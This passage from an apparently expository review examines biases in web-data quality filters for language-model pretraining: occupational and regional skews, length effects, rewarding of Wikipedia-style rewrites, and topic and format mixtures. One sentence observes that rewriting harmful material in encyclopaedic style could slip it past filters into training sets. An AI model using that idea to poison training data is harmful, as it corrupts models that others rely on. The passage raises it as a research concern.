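*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to the wider web. Crawl data rarely identifies the writer, but many websites have a page describing whoever made them. The team searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million English sites with such a page, which they recognised by words like "about-us" or "bio" in its address. They used this page to learn about each site's creator and ran the filters on one other page, chosen at random from the same site.

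They extracted three main facts from the self-descriptions:

- **Topic:** They sorted the self-descriptions into 50 clusters by vocabulary, such as law, fashion or real estate.
- **Role:** They hand-labelled 1,000 sentences and trained a model to pick out the words people use for themselves, so that it would catch "teacher" in "I am a teacher" but ignore a customer mentioned in passing. It found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages.
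- **Place:** A program found place names, used the context to decide which Alexandria or Paris the page meant, and assigned the site to the country it mentioned most. This gave a country for 63% of sites. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79% of the sites with a country label really came from that country.

Four of the ten filters were classifiers that shared a design and a sample of ordinary crawl, and differed only in their reference corpus. The others were the Wikipedia perplexity score from CCNet, a set of rules that DeepMind wrote by hand for its Gopher model, and four programs that identify a page's language. For most of the scored filters, the team tried two cutoffs, one that kept only the top 10% of pages and one that removed only the bottom 10%.

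### Correspondents and home inspectors

If a classifier's scores had nothing to do with occupation, every percentage in this table would be close to 10%:

| Reference corpus | Role most often kept by the strict cutoff | Role most often removed by the mild cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages (the Pile) | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
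| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia alone | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

Changing the reference corpus changed which occupations scored highest. The design and the rest of the training data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the scores reflect the contents of the corpus. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about software, and Wikipedia has many articles on composers and opera singers, who did well under the Wikipedia classifier. Home inspectors were among the three most-removed roles for all four classifiers, and none of the reference corpora has much about inspecting houses.

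Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason the classifiers favour some occupations over others. Within favoured occupations, pages that used more of the occupation's own terms scored even higher. In disfavoured occupations, using more of these terms either did not raise the score or lowered it further.

Lucy and colleagues ran a regression for each filter to compare the influence of topic with that of other features. For the GPT-3 replica, a page from a news site scored almost one standard deviation higher than one from a cleaning or repair business, holding length, region and type of creator fixed. Doubling a page's length added 0.14 standard deviations, so at that rate the repair business's page would have to be more than 100 times as long to score as high. All the features together explained about 12% of the variation in scores.

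The effect of length varied widely. Doubling a page's length raised its score by 0.11 standard deviations for the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites and 0.08 for the one trained on Reddit-linked pages, but only 0.02 for the one trained on Wikipedia alone. Longer pages also had lower perplexity, consistent with the tests on WikiText-2. The effect was largest, at 0.21, for fastText, a language identifier. The only obvious explanation is that longer pages give it more evidence of their language.

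Across the roles with survey ratings of prestige, occupational prestige correlated weakly with average score. The correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 for the four classifiers, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation between roles. Salary did not correlate significantly with average score for any of the four. These are simple correlations, and the link with prestige could arise because prestigious jobs involve subjects that Wikipedia and newspapers cover.

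### Two scores built on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity score ranked the 50 topics quite differently (correlation 0.382). One reason is that the classifier compares each page with the crawl as well as with Wikipedia. A dentist's page in plain, fluent English can have low perplexity and still get a low score from the classifier, because the crawl is full of similar pages. The results fit this explanation. Insurance and dental sites were among the topics with the best perplexity in the regressions, but the classifier's mild cutoff removed 16% of them.

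A developer who reports filtering for "similarity to Wikipedia" has therefore omitted important information. The perplexity score's topic ranking was much closer to fastText's, with a correlation of 0.860, even though fastText is used to detect English. Product lists are a likely reason, since a page of brand names and specifications is hard for a model trained on Wikipedia to predict and contains few ordinary English words for a language identifier to recognize.

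### Organisations and national wealth

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals scored higher than organisations on every filter. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. The strict cutoff on the GPT-3 replica kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. This is partly because organisations run most of the online shops, which score badly, and their pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. But in regressions that control for topic and length, individuals still had a small advantage on every quality score except the one from the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

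The team also tested whether a country's gross domestic product correlated with the average score of its websites. Three filters showed a weak correlation, but none showed a significant one without China, which has a very large economy and low scores.

Neither result contradicts the newspaper study, because the comparisons are so different. The newspaper study compared publications of the same kind within one country. A typical organisation in *AboutMe* is a business with something to sell, so its pages have little in common with those of a well-funded newspaper. The economic measure was total GDP, which is higher for India than for Switzerland and so is a poor guide to how well off a website's creator is. Even income per person might not reveal the effect, since people who build English-language websites are unlikely to be typical of their country.

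A simpler account can explain both audits. The classifiers' only input is the text, so a writer's wealth and education can affect the score only through topic, length and word choice. These differences are visible between two school newspapers, but they probably matter much less between a news site and a plumber's site, where the difference in subject outweighs everything else. The small correlation with prestige is in the same direction as the newspaper results. Nobody has tested this account directly, which would require adding topic and length to the regression on schools.

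### English pages from Asia

Geography matters much more for language identifiers than for most quality classifiers. Combining the regional and English-speaking-country coefficients from the regressions in *AboutMe* gives the predicted difference between a US page and an Asian page with the same topic, length and type of creator. A positive number means that the US page scores higher:

| Filter | US page minus Asian page (standard deviations) |
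|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia alone | −0.16 |
| Classifier: GPT-3 replica | −0.06 |
| Classifier: pages that Wikipedia cites | −0.03 |
| Classifier: Reddit-linked pages | +0.04 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | +0.15 |
| Language identifier: langdetect | +0.10 |
| Language identifier: fastText | +0.19 |
| Language identifier: CLD2 | +0.22 |
| Language identifier: CLD3 | +0.22 |

Three of the four quality classifiers slightly favoured the Asian page, while all four language identifiers favoured the American one. The gap can look larger without controls. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a low-scoring cluster about industrial equipment.

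Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the identifiers had labelled as non-English and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but contained names of products, people or places from elsewhere. Others were in another language, because the site mixed languages or offered a translation alongside the English. For an English-only training set, the first kind of label is an error. The second is closer to what the filter is for, but removing the whole page also discards its English text. The team didn't count how often each occurred.

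The audit probably understates the problem, at least for fastText. Its sample included only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5, so it left out the English pages that fastText misclassified most badly. However, the audit used a cutoff of 0.99 for CLD2, while the Pile's developers used CLD2 with a cutoff of 0.50, so their filter would have removed fewer pages than the audit suggests.

### Filters in current use

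Some of these filters are still part of standard pipelines. *GneissWeb* reports that FineWeb's developers used fastText to select English pages, with a minimum score of 0.65, and then applied the Gopher rules. That minimum is very close to the cutoff tested in *AboutMe*, where the lowest-scoring tenth of pages fell below 0.68 on fastText. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb, so its pages also passed both filters.

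The Gopher rules are also skewed, removing 42% of the pages from jewellery designers' sites but 16% of those from counsellors' sites. Pages most often failed because they had fewer than the required 50 words. The team thinks many of the rejected pages were mainly visual, and removing pages such as photo galleries may not hurt a text-only model much.

Reference-corpus classifiers are still common, but with different reference texts. The classifier from *DataComp-LM*, a widely used successor to GPT-3's, was trained on instruction data and the same Reddit forum as *Olmo 3*'s classifier, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). *SmolLM2* also found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% data selected by the *DataComp-LM* classifier worked well for training. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, used FineWeb-Edu and a dataset filtered by both the FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* classifiers.

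Other developers use different cutoffs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applied the DataComp-LM classifier with an extremely low threshold, just to remove noise, which should limit any skew. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering by an educational score with a cutoff that tightens during training, from the top 50% of content in one phase to the top 35% in a later one. Any skew from that score would be strongest in the later phase.

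In *AboutMe*, the favoured occupations changed with the reference corpus, so they are probably different again under these newer classifiers. Correspondents may now score lower relative to people who answer questions online. No audit published by late 2026 appears to have checked this by scoring texts grouped by who wrote them, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites the newspaper study when discussing how developers' values enter quality filters.

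Recent audits have covered related questions. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language, which is evidence about dialect and only indirectly about authors. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filtering reduced mentions of women the most, whether developers used rules or classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how the FineWeb-Edu classifier responds to style and subject. Lucy and colleagues point to an audit of image-text filters that found higher exclusion rates for some demographic groups.

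The closest recent work on geography measures the trained model. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers to about 100 languages. They translated a sample of foreign pages into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small model to predict those scores from the original text. This could have spread English-centred preferences to every other language, so they tested models with 8 billion parameters on questions about local cultures:

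| Filter used to choose the training data | Score on cultural questions |
|---|---|
| Multilingual classifier not derived from an English one | 61.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu adaptation, trained on all the languages | 61.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu adaptation, trained on English pages only | 59.3% |

Adapting the English classifier did no visible harm on average, as long as its training included pages in the other languages. The adapted classifier did better on China but worse on France and Japan. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered data, so it can't show how filtering itself affects cultural knowledge. A separate test of regional knowledge does include one. In that test, the models trained on filtered data scored 38.2% and 38.6%, compared with 38.0% without a quality classifier.

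These results are reassuring about what the models know, but they don't show whose pages the filters keep. A filter could remove the pages of most local writers in a country and still leave enough encyclopaedic text for a model to answer questions about the place.

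## Do classifiers mistake length and encyclopaedic style for quality?

The school newspapers and personal websites in the earlier audits differed in both subject and style, so it was hard to tell which affected a classifier's scores. Experimenters can separate the two by changing one feature and scoring again. Nait Saada and colleagues changed the length of the texts that a classifier learned from, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia.

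### Length and the reference corpus

OpenOrca is a collection of 3 million tasks with answers written by GPT models, and its texts are shorter than typical web pages. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca as the reference corpus to score RedPajama-V2, a large web crawl, short pages got higher scores. The classifier's only input was an embedding of 384 numbers, so it must have relied on features of the embedding that vary with length.

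The team then retrained the classifier twice, but their account is inconsistent. According to the text, both versions used longer OpenOrca texts, with a minimum length of 500 in one and 700 in the other. According to the plot's caption, only one version changed the OpenOrca lengths, and it still preferred short pages. For the other, the team chose shorter documents from the crawl, and that classifier lost the preference. If the caption is right, a minimum length alone wasn't enough, and the fix was to make the two collections similar in length. That fits the formula for an ideal classifier, in which a feature that is equally common in both collections adds nothing to the score.

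Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on the new selections and plotted their benchmark results, averaged over three runs, but they don't say whether the correction helped. Their experiment is good evidence that length affected the score, but weaker evidence that this effect was spurious, because the short pages could have been more useful for training.

In *AboutMe*, by contrast, Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher on all four reference-corpus classifiers. A likely reason is that the reference texts may be longer than ordinary web pages. In the test data for the GPT-3 replica, Gururangan and colleagues drew 30 million words from 33,000 reference documents and another 30 million from 72,000 crawled pages, an average of about 910 words per reference document and 420 per crawled page.

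The two studies used different kinds of classifier, which could also explain the reversal. But within the newer study, replacing OpenOrca with KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web documents, removed the preference for short pages even though the embedding method and crawl stayed the same. The reference corpus therefore determines whether a classifier rewards length, penalises it or mostly ignores it. The DataComp-LM classifier, which uses instruction data and forum answers as reference text, may also favour short texts, but Nait Saada and colleagues report the effect of length only for OpenOrca and KnowledgePile.

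They also looked for unwanted features by using benchmark questions as the reference corpus. The highest-scoring web pages should then have been the most similar to the benchmark questions, but in plots of the embeddings, other pages were often closer. The team suspects that the classifiers relied on spurious correlates here too. The evidence is weak because a two-dimensional plot of 384-dimensional embeddings can distort distances. The plots also don't show which features were responsible.

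### Higher accuracy, worse prediction of the reference

As the filter became stricter, the model's loss (its average prediction error) on the classifier's reference corpus usually fell at first and then rose, even while benchmark accuracy generally kept improving. The exception was the classifier that used questions from ARC-Easy, the school science benchmark, as its reference corpus, for which loss and accuracy both kept improving.

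The filter's selection rule explains the U-shaped curve. Let r(x) be the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x), which determines an ideal classifier's score. An ideal filter keeps every crawled document whose ratio reaches a cutoff τ:

p_kept(x) = p_LQ(x)/Z if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Z is the share of the crawl that survives. Reference texts with a low ratio have no counterparts in the filtered data, however common they are in the reference corpus. Here is an invented example:

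| Kind of text | Share of reference corpus | Share of crawl | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Chatty explanations | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Spam and noise | 0% | 58% | 0 |

Keeping the top 42% of this crawl removes the noise and leaves both kinds of useful text, so a model trained on it should predict the reference corpus better. Keeping the top 2% leaves only textbook prose, so the model gets no training on chatty explanations, which make up two fifths of the reference corpus, and predicts them less well. In their plain-language summary, Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter unintentionally removes parts of the dataset it was designed to imitate.

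To check this explanation, they divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by quality score. Stricter filtering steadily improved a model's predictions of the top group and sharply worsened its predictions of the bottom one. They also fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens from the top tenth and from the whole collection, and its ARC-Easy accuracy improved with the top tenth but not with the whole collection.

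The team argues that losing the low-scoring reference texts helps, because a reference text that resembles the crawl probably shares some of the crawl's faults. That is plausible for noisy text, but a clear, informal explanation would also score low if the crawl were full of similar ones. Losing such explanations would lower ARC-Easy scores only if they helped with school science.

Another method, CRISP, groups the crawl into clusters and samples from them to match the reference corpus's proportions. In the invented example, it would aim for 60% textbook prose and 40% chatty explanations. With OpenOrca as the reference corpus, models trained on CRISP's sample predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filter's selection, but were less accurate on benchmarks. With ARC-Easy as the reference corpus, matching it closely also gave better ARC-Easy results. A close match therefore helps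 when the reference corpus is the test itself, and may not help otherwise.

In another experiment, training on filtered data worked better than training on the reference data used to select it. The team took the 20% of the crawl that the OpenOrca classifier scored highest and treated it as a new reference corpus, large enough to train on without repetition. They trained a second classifier to recognise this corpus and kept the top 1% of its selection. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the reference corpus.

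This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiment compared a strict filter with a mild one. The new reference corpus was a fifth of the crawl, which nobody had curated by hand. Stricter filters had already given higher accuracy with most reference corpora. The result still undermines the common belief that developers filter only because they don't have enough reference text to train on. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would work better than an equally large collection of carefully edited books.

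No single reference corpus gave the best results on every task. KnowledgePile helped with knowledge tests such as ARC, while the combination used for the DataComp-LM classifier worked well across tasks. When the reference corpus was a set of mathematical web pages, filtering too strictly lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

### Data-conditioning

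These results leave open what a quality score should measure, if not resemblance to a reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues call the stricter standard they propose *data-conditioning*. A clean dataset is better data-conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on it has no higher loss on the *dirty* dataset than a model trained on the dirty dataset itself:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

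L is the loss, D_dirty is the dirty dataset, and θ_clean and θ_dirty are the parameters of the same model after training on the same number of samples from the clean and dirty datasets, respectively.

With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on the clean dataset could never predict dirty text better than one trained on the dirty dataset. But real training is imperfect, and a model may learn grammar so much faster from clean sentences that it predicts even the dirty ones better. If so, there is no reason to train on the dirty dataset as long as there is enough clean text.

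In the experiment with shuffled tokens, each successive dataset contained a larger share of shuffled documents. Cleaner training data usually produced better results. The main exception was the dataset with no shuffled documents, presumably because a model trained only on unshuffled documents handles shuffled ones poorly.

When the team instead divided the crawl into separate bands by the OpenOrca classifier's score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on the bottom 30% or on the top 5% itself. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest the middle bands may be more diverse. If the score ranked pages by quality in the data-conditioning sense, the model trained on the top band would have performed best.

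The two experiments differ, though, because shuffling damages a document without changing its vocabulary or subject, while selecting documents with a quality classifier changes the mix of subjects and styles. A model trained only on chemistry lessons should be bad at predicting celebrity gossip, however good the lessons are. So a score could fail the test and still contain a lot of information about quality.

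Data-conditioning at least takes little compute to check. Using models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the team fitted curves that predict loss from model size and the amount of training data. In the shuffling experiment, the predicted advantage of cleaner data mostly persisted as model size grew. It shrank with more training data, as it should if it comes from imperfect training.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

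Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting test provides more direct evidence about style. They drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep every fact, add nothing, preserve names and dates exactly, and stay within 10% of the original length. The length limit should rule out length as the explanation for a change in score.

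They scored both versions with three educational-value classifiers. One was the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The other two came from NVIDIA, where Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, trained them on ratings from two other language models. All three classifiers score pages from roughly 0 to 5:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
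| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report about 7% for FineWeb-Edu in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, but their results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The table uses the results section's figures. At a threshold of 4, about 1% of the pages newly passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier, making it the most permissive of the three at that level despite its smaller average change.

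FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of its source data, so 6% is a large addition. For every four pages that already pass, about three more would pass if they were written in an encyclopaedic style. But the great majority of rejected pages would still fail.

The agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three use the same embedding model, and Su and colleagues used the same sample of pages for their ratings as FineWeb-Edu's developers. However, the ratings came from three different language models, so the preference isn't specific to one of them.

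In one of the paper's examples, a customer reviews a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, describing how long the tea steeped and how the sweetness settled at the bottom. The Wikipedia-style version gives the same information under a formal heading and replaces "I" with "a user", which raised the FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76. Rewriting a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score of a teaching resource on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed.

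The classifier's developers recommend keeping pages whose rounded score is at least 3, so the tea review would now enter the training set. They warn in the model card, reproduced in *Text Classification*, that the classifier might overfit to "academic looking content" at the higher scores. First- or second-person pronouns also lowered scores in the school-newspaper study, which used a very different classifier.

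Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then repeated the test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, using only the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26, so a few unusual subjects can't explain the higher scores for Wikipedia's style. For books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals. Scores also differed considerably between subjects.

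The same method would work for someone trying to get harmful material into a training set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raise this possibility but didn't test it. The material would also have to pass the other filters in the pipeline.

### Whether the rewritten pages are better

A higher score after rewriting is a mistake only if the page hasn't become more useful. Rewriting can remove advertisements, repair broken sentences and put scattered facts in order. Su and colleagues noticed more noise and errors in low-scoring documents, so they rewrote those documents in the style of Wikipedia to clean them up before training. They report that this improved benchmark results.

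The rating instructions behind FineWeb-Edu also give points for good presentation. A page can get the second point even if its writing is disorganised or incoherent, but the third requires coherence and the fourth "a clear and consistent writing style". The developers therefore included clear style in what the classifier is meant to measure. If a page scores higher after a rewrite, the new score may be correct by their definition, even if the rewrite doesn't make the page more useful for training.

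Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured usefulness by training models on rewritten pages. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their results over 12 benchmarks. In each mixture below, half the tokens came from original FineWeb pages with high FineWeb-Edu scores, and half from rewrites of such pages:

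| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages scoring 0 or 1 | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages scoring 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| Mixture with textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| Mixture with lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Mixture with Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| Mixture with condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Data selected by DataComp-LM | 13.77 |
| Mixture with questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Mixture with mathematics problems | 15.31 |

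The first two rows support the filter, since a model trained on high-scoring pages did much better than one trained on low-scoring pages. The Wikipedia-style mixture gave even better results, which suggests that some of the increase in the rewriting test was justified. But lists of facts and condensed versions helped just as much, so the gain didn't depend on an encyclopaedic style. Textbook-like passages gave no gain, although they seem like the kind of text an educational-value classifier would favour.

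These experiments can't establish what happened in the rewriting test, because Niklaus and colleagues started with pages that already scored 4 or 5, while the newly admitted pages had started at 2 or below. They also used a much smaller rewriting model and different instructions. Rewriting may not always help, either. In experiments with 400-million-parameter models, *RePro* (2025) found that prompting a language model to rephrase web pages brought little overall improvement over the original text, while a rephraser trained for the task did much better.

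Tidying also can't explain every large increase. The original tea review was already coherent and had no advertisements or garbled text to remove. The new version adds no chemistry or history, and it's hard to see why a school would want it. At least for pages like this one, the classifier seems to reward looking like an encyclopaedia article.

For the average page, the cause is less certain. The classifiers process at most 512 tokens at a time, so on long pages a rewrite could raise the score by moving the main content closer to the top. The rewriting model may also have broken its instructions. In the binary-code example, it added a closing sentence recommending the resource to educators, though this didn't raise the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that noisy rewrites make their figures approximate.

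Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test a second rewrite that could separate tidiness from formality, in which the language model cleans up each page but keeps its chatty voice. If tidiness explains the increase in score, the score should rise just as much with this rewrite. They also did not train models on the newly admitted pages in both their original and rewritten forms, which would show which versions were more useful.

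### Ratings from people and language models

The preference for an encyclopaedic style may have come from the language model whose ratings the classifier was trained to copy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 documents using the same instructions, with three students per document. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a close successor to the model that FineWeb-Edu's developers used. The researchers conclude that much of the classifier's weakness comes from inflated ratings in its training data.

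That conclusion is less secure because the researchers picked the documents whose classifier scores changed the most after rewriting, where style was most likely to mislead a model. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

They also spread the sample evenly across the language model's scores, which could produce part of the gap without any inflation. An even spread from 0 to 5 averages 2.5, whereas the average FineWeb page scores about 1.2 on the classifier. When two raters agree imperfectly, documents that one of them rated unusually high tend to get more ordinary scores from the other. Suppose that people and the language model both average 1.2 across all web pages, with equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.7. People would then rate this sample at about:

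1.2 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.2) ≈ 2.1

That is 0.4 points below the language model's average, or about half the observed gap. The correlation is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that the sampling could matter.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level. Each agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. Random disagreement wouldn't by itself lower the students' average, but a different group of people might apply the same instructions more generously.

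Even if the inflation of 0.77 points is real, it might do little harm. If the language model overrated every page equally, the ranking of pages would stay the same, and FineWeb-Edu's developers chose their threshold by its benchmark results, not by the intended meaning of a score of 3. Inflation would skew the data only if it were larger for some kinds of page than for others. Llama could rate the original and rewritten versions of the same pages to test for this. If its ratings rose as much as the classifier's scores did, the classifier probably learned its preference for encyclopaedic style from the ratings.

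## How much of a quality filter's effect is a choice of topic and format?

The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored some of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's 26 subject areas much higher than others, so a filter that applies one cutoff to the whole web also favors some subjects over others. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from this selection by subject alone.

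### Counting topics and formats

The team removed noisy pages and duplicates from Common Crawl text, which left 200 billion tokens. They listed 24 topics, such as religion or computer hardware, and 24 formats, such as product page, personal blog or academic writing. A cake recipe, for example, counts as food and dining by topic and as a tutorial by format.

The large language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labelled a sample of pages by topic and format, and a much smaller model trained on those labels then labelled the whole corpus. On test pages where the large model was confident, the small one agreed with it about 94% of the time on topic and 92% on format. A page's topic is a weak predictor of its format, so the two labels capture mostly separate information.

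The team then scored every page with two classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DataComp-LM's. For each classifier they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, about 15% of the corpus, and counted what was in them. The result is the filter's implicit domain mixture:

| Category | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
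| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the topics more. The format it increased most was knowledge articles, which the team defines as neutral, objective pages from places like Wikipedia, so it also favours an encyclopaedic style. DataComp-LM's classifier increased the share of comment sections and question-and-answer forums, which fits a reference corpus that includes Reddit answers. The topic preferences of the older filters in *AboutMe* also matched their reference corpora.

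### Random pages in the same proportions

To measure the effect of these proportions, Wettig and colleagues kept the filter's mixture of categories but ignored its scores. If a filter's selection was 16% science, they drew 16% of the new training set from science pages chosen at random. Any improvement over the unfiltered corpus must then come from the mixture, because within each category a bad page was as likely to be chosen as a good one.

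They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and tested them on nine benchmarks. They also measured each model's perplexity on held-out text from the unfiltered corpus:

| Training data | MMLU | Average of nine tests | Perplexity on unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 30.3 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Random pages, same topics | 32.5 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
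| Random pages, same formats | 32.8 | 52.5 | 12.3 |
| Random pages, same topics and formats | 33.2 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DataComp-LM filter | 33.4 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Random pages, same topics and formats | 32.0 | 52.8 | 12.5 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average by 54.2 − 51.6 = 2.6 points. Its mixture alone raised it by 53.8 − 51.6 = 2.2 points. The share recovered is

2.2 / 2.6 ≈ 0.85

which the paper gives as 84%, presumably from unrounded scores. On MMLU the mixture recovered 73% of the gain. For DataComp-LM's classifier the figures were much lower, at 35% of the average gain and 56% of the gain on MMLU.

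These percentages are less precise than they look, because each is a ratio of two small differences and the paper gives no margins of error. If FineWeb-Edu's mixture had scored half a point lower or higher, the recovered share would have been 65% or 104%. The contrast between the two filters is more reliable, because DataComp-LM's mixture would have recovered only 49% even if it had scored half a point higher.

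The perplexity column shows that FineWeb-Edu's filter raised perplexity on ordinary web text by 2.6. The mixture of topics and formats accounts for only 0.8 of that, or about 31%, even though most of the benchmark gain came with it. Most of the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text came from choosing particular pages within those topics and formats, which added 0.4 points on the benchmarks.

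### The part that the mixture doesn't explain

Some of the remainder is probably quality in the usual sense. Wettig and colleagues point out that their labels ignore misspellings and factual errors, which a score for each page could detect.

The part of a filter's effect that topic and format don't explain could still include other spurious correlates. The 24 topics are broad enough that mathematics, biology and engineering all fall under science and technology, so a filter could favour one over another. Style also varies within a topic, and the rewriting test showed that style alone can change a score. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) identifies narrative structure as another property that labels for topic, format and quality leave out. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributes.

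### A loss on HellaSwag, and how to reverse it

FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered the model's score on HellaSwag from 57.5 to 56.0. In this test, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, often about an everyday activity. The filter also cut the share of pages about home and hobbies from 5.9% to 3.0%, and such pages are useful for HellaSwag.

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts a model's results on MMLU and HellaSwag from its mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. They did this separately for topics and formats, and training each set of 512 models took about as much compute as two full-size runs.

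The best data mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag were very different. The best mixture for MMLU alone was 26.3% science and technology and 1.1% home and hobbies, while the best for HellaSwag alone was 2.3% science and technology and 16.5% home and hobbies. The compromise mixture had 25.5% science and technology and 10.9% home and hobbies. It also raised the share of tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3%.

The team then applied the quality filters within this mixture, taking the highest-scoring pages in each category to fill its quota. A gardening page is now compared only with similar pages, so the cutoff differs between categories. *Olmo 3* similarly ranks pages within topics.

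| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Chosen mixture, random pages | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter within chosen mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DataComp-LM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DataComp-LM filter within chosen mixture | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, tuning the mixture turned a 1.5-point loss on HellaSwag into a 5-point gain, with almost no loss on MMLU. The team tuned the mixture for these two tests, so the other seven are a fairer check. Their average rose from 56.8 to 58.4 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 57.6 to 58.3 with DataComp-LM's.

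The table also shows that the 84% figure for the FineWeb-Edu classifier depends on the mixture. Within the classifier's own mixture, picking pages by score beat picking them at random by only 0.4 points. Within the chosen mixture, the gain was 1.6 points, about the same as for DataComp-LM's classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is evidently better at ranking pages than the first comparison suggested, at least when it doesn't also set the proportions.

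### FineWeb-Edu's concentration in a few subjects

Li and colleagues, who built CuraWeb, used a different list of 26 subjects to classify 50 million documents from each of several corpora, including the released FineWeb-Edu dataset. The three largest subjects made up 48.2% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% in CuraWeb.

They also computed the entropy of each corpus's subjects:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

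where p is a subject's share. Entropy is highest when all subjects are equally common, which for 26 subjects gives 4.70 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts it into an effective number of subjects, meaning how many equally common subjects would give the same entropy:

| Corpus | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
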